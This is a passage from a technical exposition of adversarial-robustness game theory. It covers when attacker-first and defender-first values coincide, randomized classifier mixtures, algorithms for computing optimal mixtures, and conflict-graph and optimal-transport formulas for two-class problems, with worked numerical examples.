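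If quasi-convexity fails, the two values can differ even when every other hypothesis holds. Suppose all the data are at 0 with the label "+", and the budget is 1. The classifier $g_c$ labels points within distance 1/2 of $c$ as "−" and all other points as "+", and the defender may choose any $c$ from −1 to 1.

- Defender first: the attacker moves all the data to $c$, and the error rate is 1.
- Attacker first: the attacker sends half of the data to −1/2 and half to 1/2. Every allowed $c$ is within 1/2 of at least one of these places, so the error rate is at least 1/2. The attacker can't guarantee more, because $g_{-1}$ and $g_1$ answer "−" in regions that don't overlap, and one of those regions contains at most half of the data.

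The gap between the sup-inf and inf-sup values is 1/2, even though the parameters form a closed interval, which is convex and compact, and the attacker's side meets all of Fan's conditions. A convex set of parameters is therefore not enough to make the two values equal.

### When the loss is convex in the parameters

The classical theorems do apply to deterministic classifiers if the loss is convex in the parameters. Let $\Theta$ be a convex set of parameters, and let the loss $\ell(\theta,(x,y))$ be bounded, upper semicontinuous in the input, and convex in $\theta$ for every input and label. If closed balls in the input space are compact, Meunier and colleagues show that

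$$\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ \inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

The proof consists of checking Fan's hypotheses. The attacker's side is the same as before, with the expected loss in place of the error rate. On the defender's side, convexity gives, for any two parameters and any weight $\lambda$,

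$$\ell(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2,(x,y))\;\le\;\lambda\,\ell(\theta_1,(x,y))+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\theta_2,(x,y)).$$

Averaging both sides over any attacked distribution preserves the inequality. Against every attack, the classifier with the averaged parameter therefore does at least as well as the two classifiers do on weighted average, which is Fan's condition.

The attacker always has an optimal attack here. Meunier and colleagues add that the defender has an optimal parameter if $\Theta$ is compact, but the loss must also be lower semicontinuous in $\theta$. For example, a loss that equals $\theta$ for $0<\theta\le1$ and 1 at $\theta=0$ is convex on the compact set $[0,1]$ but has no minimum.

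The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\cdot\text{score})$, illustrates the theorem. Use it with the scores $wx-\tfrac12$ and the earlier data: label −1 has probability 1/2 at 0, label +1 has probability 1/4 at each of −1 and 1, and the budget is 1. Let $w$ be any slope from −1 to 1. If the defender goes first, the attacker moves each point to where its loss is largest:

- The label −1 mass moves a distance of 1 in the direction that raises its score, for a loss of $\tfrac12+|w|$.
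- One of the +1 points moves to 0, for a loss of $\tfrac32$.
- The other +1 point moves outwards to a distance of 2 from 0, for a loss of $\tfrac32+2|w|$.

The expected loss is $1+|w|$, so the defender chooses $w=0$ and the value is 1. An attacker who goes first can move everything to 0, where the expected loss is 1 for every slope, so the two values are equal, as the theorem implies.

If the defender may use only the slopes −1 and 1, the set of allowed slopes is no longer convex, and the defender-first value rises to 2. An attacker who goes first does best by moving half of the label −1 mass in each direction and both +1 points outwards, which gives an expected loss of 5/4 for either slope. The gap between the two values is 3/4, even though the loss is convex.

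The theorem is of limited use for neural networks. The hinge loss is convex in the score, but a network's score is generally not linear in its weights, so the loss is generally not convex in the weights. Meunier and colleagues also caution that convex losses are poor substitutes for the 0–1 loss under attack, a problem discussed in a later section.

### The conditions are sufficient, not necessary

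The gap may still be zero when one of the theorem's hypotheses fails, as it is for thresholds. Against any threshold $t$, an optimal attack moves every "−" point right and every "+" point left by the full budget. This attack doesn't depend on $t$, so the attacker does equally well going first. The two values are therefore equal for any data on the line and any budget, even though the error rate is not quasi-convex. With the points at 1 and 2 and a budget of 1/4, the attack moves them to 0.75 and 2.25, and both values are 1/2.

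Fan also gives an exact criterion for games in which both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous on both sides, as in Sion's theorem. The values are equal if and only if, for every finite list of classifiers $f_i$ and every finite list of attacks $Q_k$, there are a classifier $f_0$ and an attack $Q_0$ with

$$R(f_0,Q_k)\le R(f_i,Q_0)\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } k.$$

This criterion doesn't involve convexity. It fails for $f_1$ and $f_2$ when the list of attacks contains the one that sends all label −1 mass left and the one that sends it all right. Whichever classifier serves as $f_0$, one of those attacks gives it an error rate of 1, so $Q_0$ would have to give both classifiers an error rate of 1. No attack can do this, because the two classifiers' error rates average at most 3/4 under any attack.

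One way around the problem on the defender's side is to allow mixtures of classifiers, which makes the defender's set convex and the payoff linear in the mixture. The other is to prove equality without convexity, as Pydi and Jog do for two classes. They note that Fan's theorem does not apply when the defender may choose any decision region, and use tools from optimal transport and robust statistics instead.

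## How does randomising the classifier make the two values equal?

Fan's argument fails for deterministic classifiers at its last step, where a single classifier must do as well as a weighted average of several. A mixture is such a weighted average, so the step always holds when the defender may use mixtures. Pinot and colleagues had proposed mixtures as a defense but left open whether the game with mixtures has an equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved that the two values are equal, which gives at least an approximate equilibrium.

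### A game with three classifiers

The data are the inputs 0 and 10 on a line, each with probability 1/2 and both with the label "+". The budget is 1. The defender has three classifiers, which answer "+" everywhere except within 1/2 of certain points: −1 and 9 for $h_1$, −1 and 11 for $h_2$, and 1 for $h_3$. (A classifier that always answers "+" would be perfect, but this defender doesn't have it.)

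| Attack | Classifiers it fools |
|---|---|
| Move 0 to −1 | $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| Move 0 to 1 | $h_3$ |
| Move 10 to 9 | $h_1$ |
| Move 10 to 11 | $h_2$ |

The attacker can fool each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ on both inputs, so both have an adversarial risk of 1. It can fool $h_3$ only on the input 0, so $h_3$ has a risk of 1/2 and is the best single classifier.

Now let the defender draw $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_3$ with probabilities $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. The attacker moves each input to the side where it fools the larger share of the mixture, so the risk is

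$$R_\varepsilon(\lambda)=\tfrac12\max(\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\ \lambda_3)+\tfrac12\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2).$$

Equal weights give 1/2, which is no better than $h_3$ alone. The weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) give 3/8.

No mixture can guarantee an error rate below 3/8. An attacker who goes first can move a quarter of the mass at 0 to −1 and the rest to 1, and split the mass at 10 evenly between 9 and 11. Each of the three classifiers then has an error rate of 3/8, and so does every mixture of them. By weak duality, both values of the game with mixtures are 3/8.

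### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Theta$ be the set of classifier parameters and $\mu$ a probability distribution over $\Theta$, that is, a mixture. Under the assumptions from the previous section (closed balls in the input space are compact, and the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input and lies between 0 and some number $M$), Meunier and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

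The theorem holds for any number of classes. It doesn't require $\Theta$ to be convex or compact, or the loss to be convex, so it covers the 0–1 loss of neural networks with continuous activation functions, given the tie rule from the previous section.

The proof checks the conditions of Fan's theorem. If the defender draws a classifier from mixture $\mu_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and from mixture $\mu_2$ otherwise, the result is also a mixture, and its expected loss against any attack is the weighted average of the two expected losses. The set of mixtures is therefore convex, and the payoff is linear in the mixture. The payoff is also linear in the attack, as before, so it is bilinear.

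As explained in the previous section, the attack set is convex and compact. The remaining condition of Fan's theorem is that the payoff of a fixed mixture never drops in the limit of a sequence of attacks. By assumption, each classifier's loss has this property as a function of the input. Because the losses are bounded, Fatou's lemma, a standard result on limits of averages, extends the property to the average over infinitely many classifiers. A similar limit argument extends it from single inputs to distributions of inputs. Fan's theorem then implies that the two values are equal and that an optimal attack exists.

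The proof uses the budget only to show that the attack set is convex and compact. Meunier and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for other compact sets of distributions defined by a Wasserstein distance.

### What the theorem implies for deterministic classifiers

Allowing mixtures lowers the defender-first value in the example from 1/2 to 3/8. It can't change the attacker-first value in any game, because a defender who moves second knows the distribution, and some single classifier does at least as well against it as any given mixture.

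The attacker-first value for deterministic classifiers therefore equals the attacker-first value for mixtures, which by the theorem equals the lowest risk of any mixture. This gives an exact formula for the gap:

$$\text{gap for deterministic classifiers}\;=\;\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}R_\varepsilon(\theta)\;-\;\inf_{\mu}R_\varepsilon(\mu).$$

The gap is the amount by which randomization can reduce the defender's risk. In the example, it is 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8. So if mixtures can't improve on the best deterministic classifiers in a set, the order of play doesn't matter for that set.

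### Exact and approximate equilibria

The attacker always has an optimal attack in this setting, but the defender may have no optimal mixture. In that case, the equilibrium is only approximate and pairs the optimal attack with a mixture whose risk is within some small $\delta$ of the value.

With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists, because the risk is continuous in the weights and the set of possible weights is compact. With infinitely many, it is enough that $\Theta$ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameter, the same conditions that gave an optimal parameter for convex losses. The 0–1 loss is often not lower semicontinuous, as with thresholds, and then an optimal mixture may not exist.

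Suppose half of the data is a "+" point at 2 and the other half is "−" points spread evenly from 0 to 1. The budget is 1/2, and the defender may use any threshold $t$ from 0 to 2, with "+" above the threshold and ties counted as errors. The attacker shifts the "+" point to 1.5 and the "−" points to the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. A threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 has a risk of $(1.5-t)/2$, so a threshold of 1.49 has a risk of 0.005. But at 1.5 the "+" point lies on the threshold, and the risk jumps to 1/2. The value of the game is 0, but every threshold and every mixture of thresholds makes some errors under this attack.

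### The attacker must not see the draw

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the mixture but not which classifier the defender draws from it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) specifies that the attacker knows every classifier and its probability, can compute gradients and can query the system without limit, but can't predict or influence the draw.

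The formulas for a hidden and a visible draw differ only in the order of the average over classifiers and the supremum over moves:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\,\ell(h(x'),y)\Big]}_{\text{hidden draw}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\ \ell(h(x'),y)\Big]}_{\text{visible draw}}.$$

On the left, the attacker must choose one destination for each input to use against the whole mixture, while on the right it can choose a different destination for each classifier. The right-hand side is the average of the classifiers' adversarial risks, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. If the attacker sees which classifier is drawn, the defender therefore does at least as well with the best single classifier.

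With weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the risk is 3/8 when the adversary does not see which classifier is drawn. Seeing the draw before attacking raises the risk to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$, which is worse than the 1/2 that $h_3$ achieves alone.

Whether the defender draws one classifier for all inputs or a new one each time doesn't affect the expected error on a single attempt, but it matters if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the defender keeps one classifier, the attacker can discover which one it is by testing inputs. With a new draw each time, the attacker can resubmit the same input until it works. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a randomized classifier that is right with probability $p$ on one attempt is right on all of $N$ independent attempts with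 probability only $p^N$.

Suppose the attacker in the example has ten attempts per input and needs only one success. Against the optimal mixture, each attempt works with probability 1/2 on the input 0 and 1/4 on the input 10, so the attacker succeeds at least once on about 97% of the data. Against $h_3$, repeated attempts don't help, and the attacker still succeeds on only 50%. The best mixture for a single attempt can therefore be a poor choice against an attacker who can retry.

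Lucas and colleagues also replaced the random noise in three published defenses with fixed noise and attacked both versions. For two of the defenses, the change made almost no difference once the defense averaged over several noisy copies of the input. For the third, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic part of the defense, but the 21-point drop is consistent with the theory, since the attacker can predict fixed noise.

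### Computing the best mixture

For a finite set of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Find the attack that does the most harm to the current mixture.
2. Record the expected loss of each classifier under this attack in a vector $g$.
3. Subtract $\eta g$ from the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Replace the result with the nearest vector of probabilities (a projection).

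For $T$ planned rounds, the step size is $\eta=2/(M\sqrt{LT})$. The algorithm works because, for a fixed attack, the expected loss is a linear function of the weights with slope $g$. The adversarial risk is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex. The slope of the function that is largest at the current weights is a subgradient, which means that for any other weights $\lambda'$

$$R_\varepsilon(\lambda')\;\ge\;R_\varepsilon(\lambda)+g\cdot(\lambda'-\lambda).$$

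In the three-classifier game, $M=1$ and $L=3$, so planning for 48 rounds gives a step size of 1/6. When the weights are equal, the best attack moves the input 0 to −1, which fools two classifiers. Moving the input 10 in either direction is equally good, and we let the attacker choose 9. Under this attack, $h_1$ is wrong on both inputs, $h_2$ on one and $h_3$ on neither, so $g=(1,\tfrac12,0)$. Subtracting $g/6$ from the weights leaves (1/6, 1/4, 1/3). These add up to 3/4, so the projection adds 1/12 to each entry.

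| Steps taken | Weights | Best attack | $g$ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 to −1, 10 to 9 | (1, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1/4, 1/3, 5/12) | 0 to −1, 10 to 11 | (1/2, 1, 0) | 11/24 |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0 to −1, 10 to 9 (tied) | (1, 1/2, 0) | 3/8 |
| 3 | (1/6, 1/4, 7/12) | 0 to 1, 10 to 11 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 5/12 |

The algorithm reaches the optimum after two steps and overshoots on the third. A subgradient step doesn't always lower the risk, so the defender must keep the best weights found so far.

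The guarantee allows for imperfect attacks. Suppose that in every round, each classifier's expected loss under the attack found is within $\delta$ of its loss under a true best response. Then the best weights found satisfy

$$\min_t R_\varepsilon(\lambda_t)-\min_\lambda R_\varepsilon(\lambda)\;\le\;2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}.$$

To prove this, Meunier and colleagues track the distance to an optimal weight vector $\lambda^*$. Each step satisfies

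$$\|\lambda_t-\lambda^*\|^2\le\|\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda^*\|^2-2\eta\big[R_\varepsilon(\lambda_{t-1})-R_\varepsilon(\lambda^*)\big]+4\eta\delta+\eta^2M^2L.$$

As long as the current risk is well above the optimum, the weights move closer to $\lambda^*$, which can't go on forever. Summing the inequalities over all rounds, bounding the squared starting distance by 4 and substituting the step size gives the result.

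This worst-case bound can be very loose. For the 48 rounds planned above, it guarantees only that the risk is within 1/2 of the optimum, although the algorithm found the optimum after two steps. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with three classifiers and perfect attacks would take 120,000 rounds.

For a very small set of classifiers, the optimal weights can be found without iteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that the risk is piecewise linear in the weights for any classifiers, so it is enough to check the corners of the pieces. With two classifiers, either a single one or a fair coin between them is optimal. With three, there are ten candidates: the three single classifiers, the three fair coins between two of them, equal weights, and the three mixtures that give one classifier 1/2 and the others 1/4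 each, which is the kind that is optimal in the example.

### The attack is the hard part

The algorithm needs a strong attack on the mixture in every round. To find one, the attacker must look for a single point that fools as many classifiers as possible. This problem is generally NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Meunier and colleagues show that finding the best attack is NP-hard for linear classifiers with equal weights. Let the input be 0 and the label +1, and let classifier $k$ give the score $\langle\theta_k,\tau\rangle$ to the attacked input $\tau$. The attacker chooses $\tau$ to make as many of these scores as possible zero or negative. This is the same as finding a linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on a data set, with $\tau$ as the classifier and the $\theta_k$ as data, which is known to be NP-hard.

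*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows that the number of classifiers makes the problem hard. With $n$ linear classifiers and $k$ labels, the combinations of predicted labels divide the input space into at most $k^n$ convex regions. An attacker can find the nearest point in each region by convex optimization, then pick the best region within the budget. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of classifiers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with $n$.

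A weak attack makes a mixture look safer than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that stronger attacks broke the two-classifier mixture of Pinot and colleagues. That mixture used weights of 0.9 and 0.1. These can't be the only optimal weights for two classifiers, because there is always an optimum that either uses one classifier alone or weights both equally.

To avoid the exact search, Meunier and colleagues propose an entropic version of the game. It charges the attacker for concentrating on a few destinations, in proportion to a parameter $\alpha$. The worst loss around each data point $(x_i,y_i)$ then becomes a smooth average over the ball of allowed moves:

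$$\alpha\,\log\ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\text{uniform on the ball}}\Big[\exp\big(\bar\ell(u)/\alpha\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar\ell(u)$ is the mixture's expected loss if the attacker moves $x_i$ to $u$. For small $\alpha$, the largest losses dominate the average, and the formula approaches the true maximum. Take the input 10 in the example with the optimal weights. The attacker can fool a quarter of the mixture on half of the ball and nothing on the other half, so the true maximum is 0.25. The formula gives 0.189 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.243 for $\alpha=0.01$.

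The defender can estimate the average by sampling points from the ball. The resulting objective is smooth and convex in the weights, so accelerated gradient descent gets within a distance proportional to $1/T^2$ of the minimum after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the first algorithm. A small $\alpha$ makes the formula accurate but the sampling guarantee useless, because the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$. For $M=1$, this factor is about 22,000 when $\alpha=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ when $\alpha=0.01$. In their image experiments, Meunier and colleagues replaced the uniform samples with the results of five short gradient attacks from different starting points.

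### Other ways to find the mixture

Perdomo and Singer had already used multiplicative weights to compute equilibria for finite sets of classifiers. In each round, this method multiplies each classifier's weight by a factor that decreases as its loss under the latest attack increases, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with $\ln L$, which is about 7 for 1,000 classifiers, whereas the subgradient bound grows with $L$. Averaging the weights and the attacks over all rounds also gives an approximately optimal mixture and an approximately optimal attack.

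Perdomo and Singer apply the method to one data point at a time. This loses generality in the game considered here, because the same mixture must be used for every data point, although they argue that it does not. In the three-classifier example, the game on the input 0 alone has a value of 1/2, and the game on the input 10 alone has a value of 0, since $h_3$ is safe there. The average of these values is 1/4, but the value of the full game is 3/8. The method still works if each update uses the average loss over all data points.

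Dbouk and Shanbhag use subgradient steps whose size shrinks as $a/t$ in round $t$, for some constant $a$. With these steps, the defender doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance, and the risk converges to the optimum from any starting weights. However, the guarantee is weaker, because the error bound after $T$ rounds falls only in proportion to $1/\ln T$.

These methods choose weights for classifiers that already exist. To train the classifiers as well, Dbouk and Shanbhag add them one at a time. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole current mixture, including itself. The algorithm periodically recomputes the weights. Meunier and colleagues alternate between training the networks and updating the weights. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that this heuristic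 is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

Xie and colleagues update the network parameters and the weights together in every round, with a gradient step for the parameters and a multiplicative step for the weights. The attack uses gradient steps with added random noise to sample approximately from the attacker's optimal distribution in the entropic game. They prove convergence to an equilibrium of the original game at a rate of $1/T$, where $T$ is the running time, but only for an idealized version with continuous time and a general distribution over parameters. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which takes discrete steps with a fixed number of networks.

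Analysing the attacker's side of the finite game can also show that the defender has a good mixture, without searching for that mixture. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, ask whether some randomized attack forces at least a given expected loss on every classifier in a set. They prove that this question is NP-hard and translate it into constraints that standard solvers can handle. If the solver proves that no randomized attack forces an expected loss of at least, say, 0.4 on every classifier, the minimax theorem implies that some mixture of the classifiers has an adversarial risk below 0.4.

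## Why are the values equal in two-class problems when every classifier is allowed?

Allowing mixtures of classifiers makes the two values equal because it makes the defender's set of strategies convex. With two classes and no limit on the classifier, the values are also equal when the defender uses only deterministic classifiers, even though these do not form a convex set. For finitely many data points, this follows from a classical theorem about graphs, and transport plans extend the result to continuous data.

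### The conflict graph

Suppose the data consist of finitely many points, each with a class, A or B, and a probability, which we call its weight. The conflict graph has these points as its vertices, with an edge between an A point and a B point if the attacker can move both to the same place. In Euclidean space, this means that the points are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The graph is bipartite because every edge joins an A point to a B point.

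We say a classifier protects a data point if it gives the correct label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of that point. The adversarial risk is then the total weight of the unprotected points. No classifier can protect both ends of an edge, because it would have to give two different labels at a location within $\varepsilon$ of both. The unprotected points therefore include at least one end of every edge, which means they form a vertex cover.

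Conversely, the defender can turn any vertex cover $C$ into a classifier that protects every point outside $C$. The classifier outputs A within $\varepsilon$ of each A point outside $C$ and B everywhere else, so it protects those A points. It also protects every B point outside $C$. If it output A somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of such a B point, that place would also lie within $\varepsilon$ of an A point outside $C$. The edge between the two points would then have neither end in $C$, which is impossible for a vertex cover. So the defender-first value is exactly the smallest weight of any vertex cover.

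The attacker works with pairs. For each edge between an A point $a$ and a B point $b$, it takes an amount $f(a,b)$ of mass from each end and moves both portions to a shared place. It can't use more mass than a point has, so

$$\sum_b f(a,b)\le w(a)\quad\text{for every }a,\qquad \sum_a f(a,b)\le w(b)\quad\text{for every }b,$$

where $w$ is the weight. Whatever label a classifier gives at the shared place, it is wrong about one member of each pair. Every classifier's error rate is therefore at least the sum of all the $f(a,b)$. This is a flow problem: picture water that runs from a source through the A points, along the edges, through the B points and into a drain, with each point's weight limiting how much can pass through it. The attacker-first value is at least the largest possible flow.

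### Why the largest flow equals the lightest cover

Take a flow with the largest possible total and mark points by three rules:

- Mark every A point that has weight left over.
- When an A point has a mark, mark every B point that shares an edge with it.
- When a B point has a mark, mark every A point that sends flow to it.

Once the rules add no more marks, no marked B point has weight left over. If one did, we could trace the marks back to an A point that also has weight left over. Following the path from that A point to the B point, the attacker could add a little flow on each edge crossed from A to B and remove the same amount on each edge crossed from B to A. This would increase the total flow, which is impossible because we started with the largest flow.

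Let $C$ consist of the unmarked A points and the marked B points. It is a vertex cover, because an edge with a marked A point also has a marked B point. The flow uses the full weight of every point in $C$. It also never runs from an unmarked A point to a marked B point, since the third rule would have marked the A point. Each unit of flow therefore passes through exactly one point of $C$, and the weight of $C$ equals the total flow. Combined with weak duality, this gives

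$$\text{attacker-first}\ \ge\ \text{largest flow}\ =\ \text{lightest cover}\ =\ \text{defender-first}\ \ge\ \text{attacker-first},$$

so all four numbers are equal.

The proof requires the graph to be bipartite. With three or more classes, the graph can contain odd cycles, and then the largest flow may not equal the weight of the lightest cover.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a version for continuous data with two equally likely classes. They note that in finite spaces the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, that in a bipartite graph the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size. Their proof follows chains of paired points, much as the marks above do.

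### Four points on a line

Let the adversary's budget be 1. Class A has weight 0.3 at 0 and 0.2 at 3, and class B has weight 0.1 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 4.5. Neighboring points are 1.5 apart, so the adversary can move both to the same place. The only other pair from different classes, 0 and 4.5, is too far apart for this. The conflict graph is therefore a path through 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5.

Suppose the attacker first pairs the point at 3 with each of its neighbors, 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2. All the weight at 0 is left over, so 0 gets a mark. The marks then spread to 1.5, back to 3 and on to 4.5, which has 0.3 left over. The attacker can therefore raise the total to 0.3 by pairing 1.5 with 0 instead, which frees 0.1 at 3 to pair with 4.5. Now the marks stop at 1.5, because 3 is no longer paired with it. The cover consists of the unmarked A point at 3 and the marked B point at 1.5, which together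 weigh 0.3.

The attacker moves the paired mass at 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, and the paired mass at 3 and 4.5 to 3.75. It can move the unpaired mass with it, since this doesn't reduce the error.

| Place after the attack | Mass of class A | Mass of class B | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3.75 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every classifier has an error rate of at least 0.3 on this distribution. The defender can achieve 0.3 by answering A from −1 to 1 and B everywhere else. This protects the points at 0 and 4.5. The attacker can cause an error by moving the point at 1.5 to 1, and the classifier gets the point at 3 wrong even without an attack.

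Classifying the point at 3 correctly as well can raise the adversarial risk. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point gets all four right when there is no adversary. But its label changes at 0.75, 2.25 and 3.75, and every data point lies within 1 of such a change, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 1.

### Replacing a random classifier with a threshold

If the two values are equal for deterministic classifiers, mixtures can't lower the risk any further. We can also show this directly by turning any soft classifier for two classes into a deterministic one that is at least as good.

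Call the classes + and −, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the soft classifier answers + at $x$. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h^t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers + where $h(x)>t$ and − elsewhere. If we draw $t$ uniformly at random, $h^t$ answers + at $x$ with probability exactly $h(x)$:

$$h(x)=\int_0^1 \mathbf 1[h(x)>t]\,dt.$$

The soft classifier is therefore equivalent to a mixture of its own threshold classifiers. Hiding the draw, which usually hurts the attacker, makes no difference here. To attack a − point, the attacker moves it to where $h$ is highest within the budget, and this fools $h^t$ whenever any allowed move does. To attack a + point, it moves the point to where $h$ is lowest. The best move is the same for every $t$, so

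$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^t)\,dt.$$

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is never larger than the left, and that the two are equal if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values. The two sides are also equal for every other measurable $h$. If $h$ has no highest or lowest value among the points the adversary can reach, we can use its supremum or infimum over those points instead. At each data point, this changes the result for at most one value of $t$, which doesn't affect the integral.

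An average can't be smaller than all the numbers in it, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than that of $h$.

We can check this on the game with $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the section on weak duality. The fair coin answers +1 with probability 1/2 to the left of −1/2 and to the right of 1/2, and with probability 0 in between. For thresholds below 1/2, the resulting classifier answers +1 on both outer regions and −1 in the middle. An attacker with a budget of 1 can fool it on every point, so its risk is 1. For thresholds of 1/2 or more, the classifier always answers −1 and has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the coin. Thresholding thus produces the constant classifier that we previously had to add to the defender's options by hand.

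The game with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ gives a more uneven average. All its data have the label +, and the optimal mixture uses the weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

| Threshold | Where the threshold classifier answers − | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | nowhere | 0 |
| From 1/2 to just below 3/4 | near −1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| From 3/4 to just below 1 | near −1, 1, 9 and 11 | 1 |

The risk of the mixture is the average, $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot1=\tfrac38$. The best threshold classifier makes no errors, but it is not one of the defender's three classifiers. The argument therefore requires a defender who can use any classifier, or at least the threshold classifiers of every mixture.

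For a finite mixture, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote that outputs + if the classifiers that output + have a combined weight above $t$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that $M$ classifiers produce at most $2^M$ different threshold classifiers, and only $M$ if the weights are equal.

They also apply the result to defenses that add random noise to the input. There, the threshold classifier computes the probability that the noisy input gets the answer + and compares it with $t$. Randomized smoothing, a common method for building classifiers with provable robustness, does the same with $t=1/2$. But a threshold of 1/2 isn't always the right choice. In the table above, it gives a risk of 1/2, which is worse than the mixture's, while any lower threshold gives a risk of 0.

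### The transport formula

For continuous data, pairing the two classes becomes a transport problem. Let the classes be equally likely, with distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs every grain of class 0 with a grain of class 1. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the smallest possible share of pairs that lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_\pi\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\big].$$

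In Euclidean space, both values of the game are

$$\frac{1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)}{2}.$$

In the four-point example, each class has a total weight of 0.5, and the attacker can pair up 0.3 of it, so the share out of reach is 0.4. The formula then gives $(1-0.4)/2=0.3$, as before. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the formula for the defender-first value with a slightly different cost, and Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof in 2019.

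We start with the defender. Let $S$ be the region where a classifier answers 1. It protects the class 1 points whose whole $\varepsilon$-ball lies inside $S$, and we write $S^{-\varepsilon}$ for the set of such points. It fails on the class 0 points within $\varepsilon$ of $S$, a set that we write as $S^{+\varepsilon}$. Its adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(p_1(S^{-\varepsilon})-p_0(S^{+\varepsilon})\big)\Big],$$

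so the defender wants the difference in the round brackets to be as large as possible. Pydi and Jog show that it is enough to consider closed regions.

Let $E=S^{-\varepsilon}$ be the set that the classifier protects for class 1. Any point within $2\varepsilon$ of $E$ can be reached by a step of at most $\varepsilon$ that stays in $S$, followed by another step of at most $\varepsilon$, so it lies in $S^{+\varepsilon}$. Protecting $E$ therefore costs the defender all the class 0 mass within $2\varepsilon$ of $E$. It need not cost more, because the defender can take $S$ to be the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $E$. Writing $E^{2\varepsilon}$ for the points within $2\varepsilon$ of $E$, the largest possible difference is

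$$\sup_E\ \big[p_1(E)-p_0(E^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that this number equals $D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)$. It can't be larger, because class 1 mass in $E$ can be paired within reach only with class 0 mass in $E^{2\varepsilon}$. If $E$ holds more class 1 mass than $E^{2\varepsilon}$ holds class 0 mass, the excess must be paired out of reach. His theorem also implies that $E$ can be chosen so that this excess comes arbitrarily close to accounting for all the pairs out of reach.

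The attacker tries to maximize the Bayes error of the attacked data, which is $(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_0,q_1))/2$ if the attacked classes have distributions $q_0$ and $q_1$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. To make this distance small, the attacker takes the best transport plan, moves each pair within reach to the midpoint between its members, and leaves the other pairs alone. A share $1-D_\varepsilon$ of each class then coincides with an equal share of the other, so the total variation distance is at most $D_\varepsilon$.

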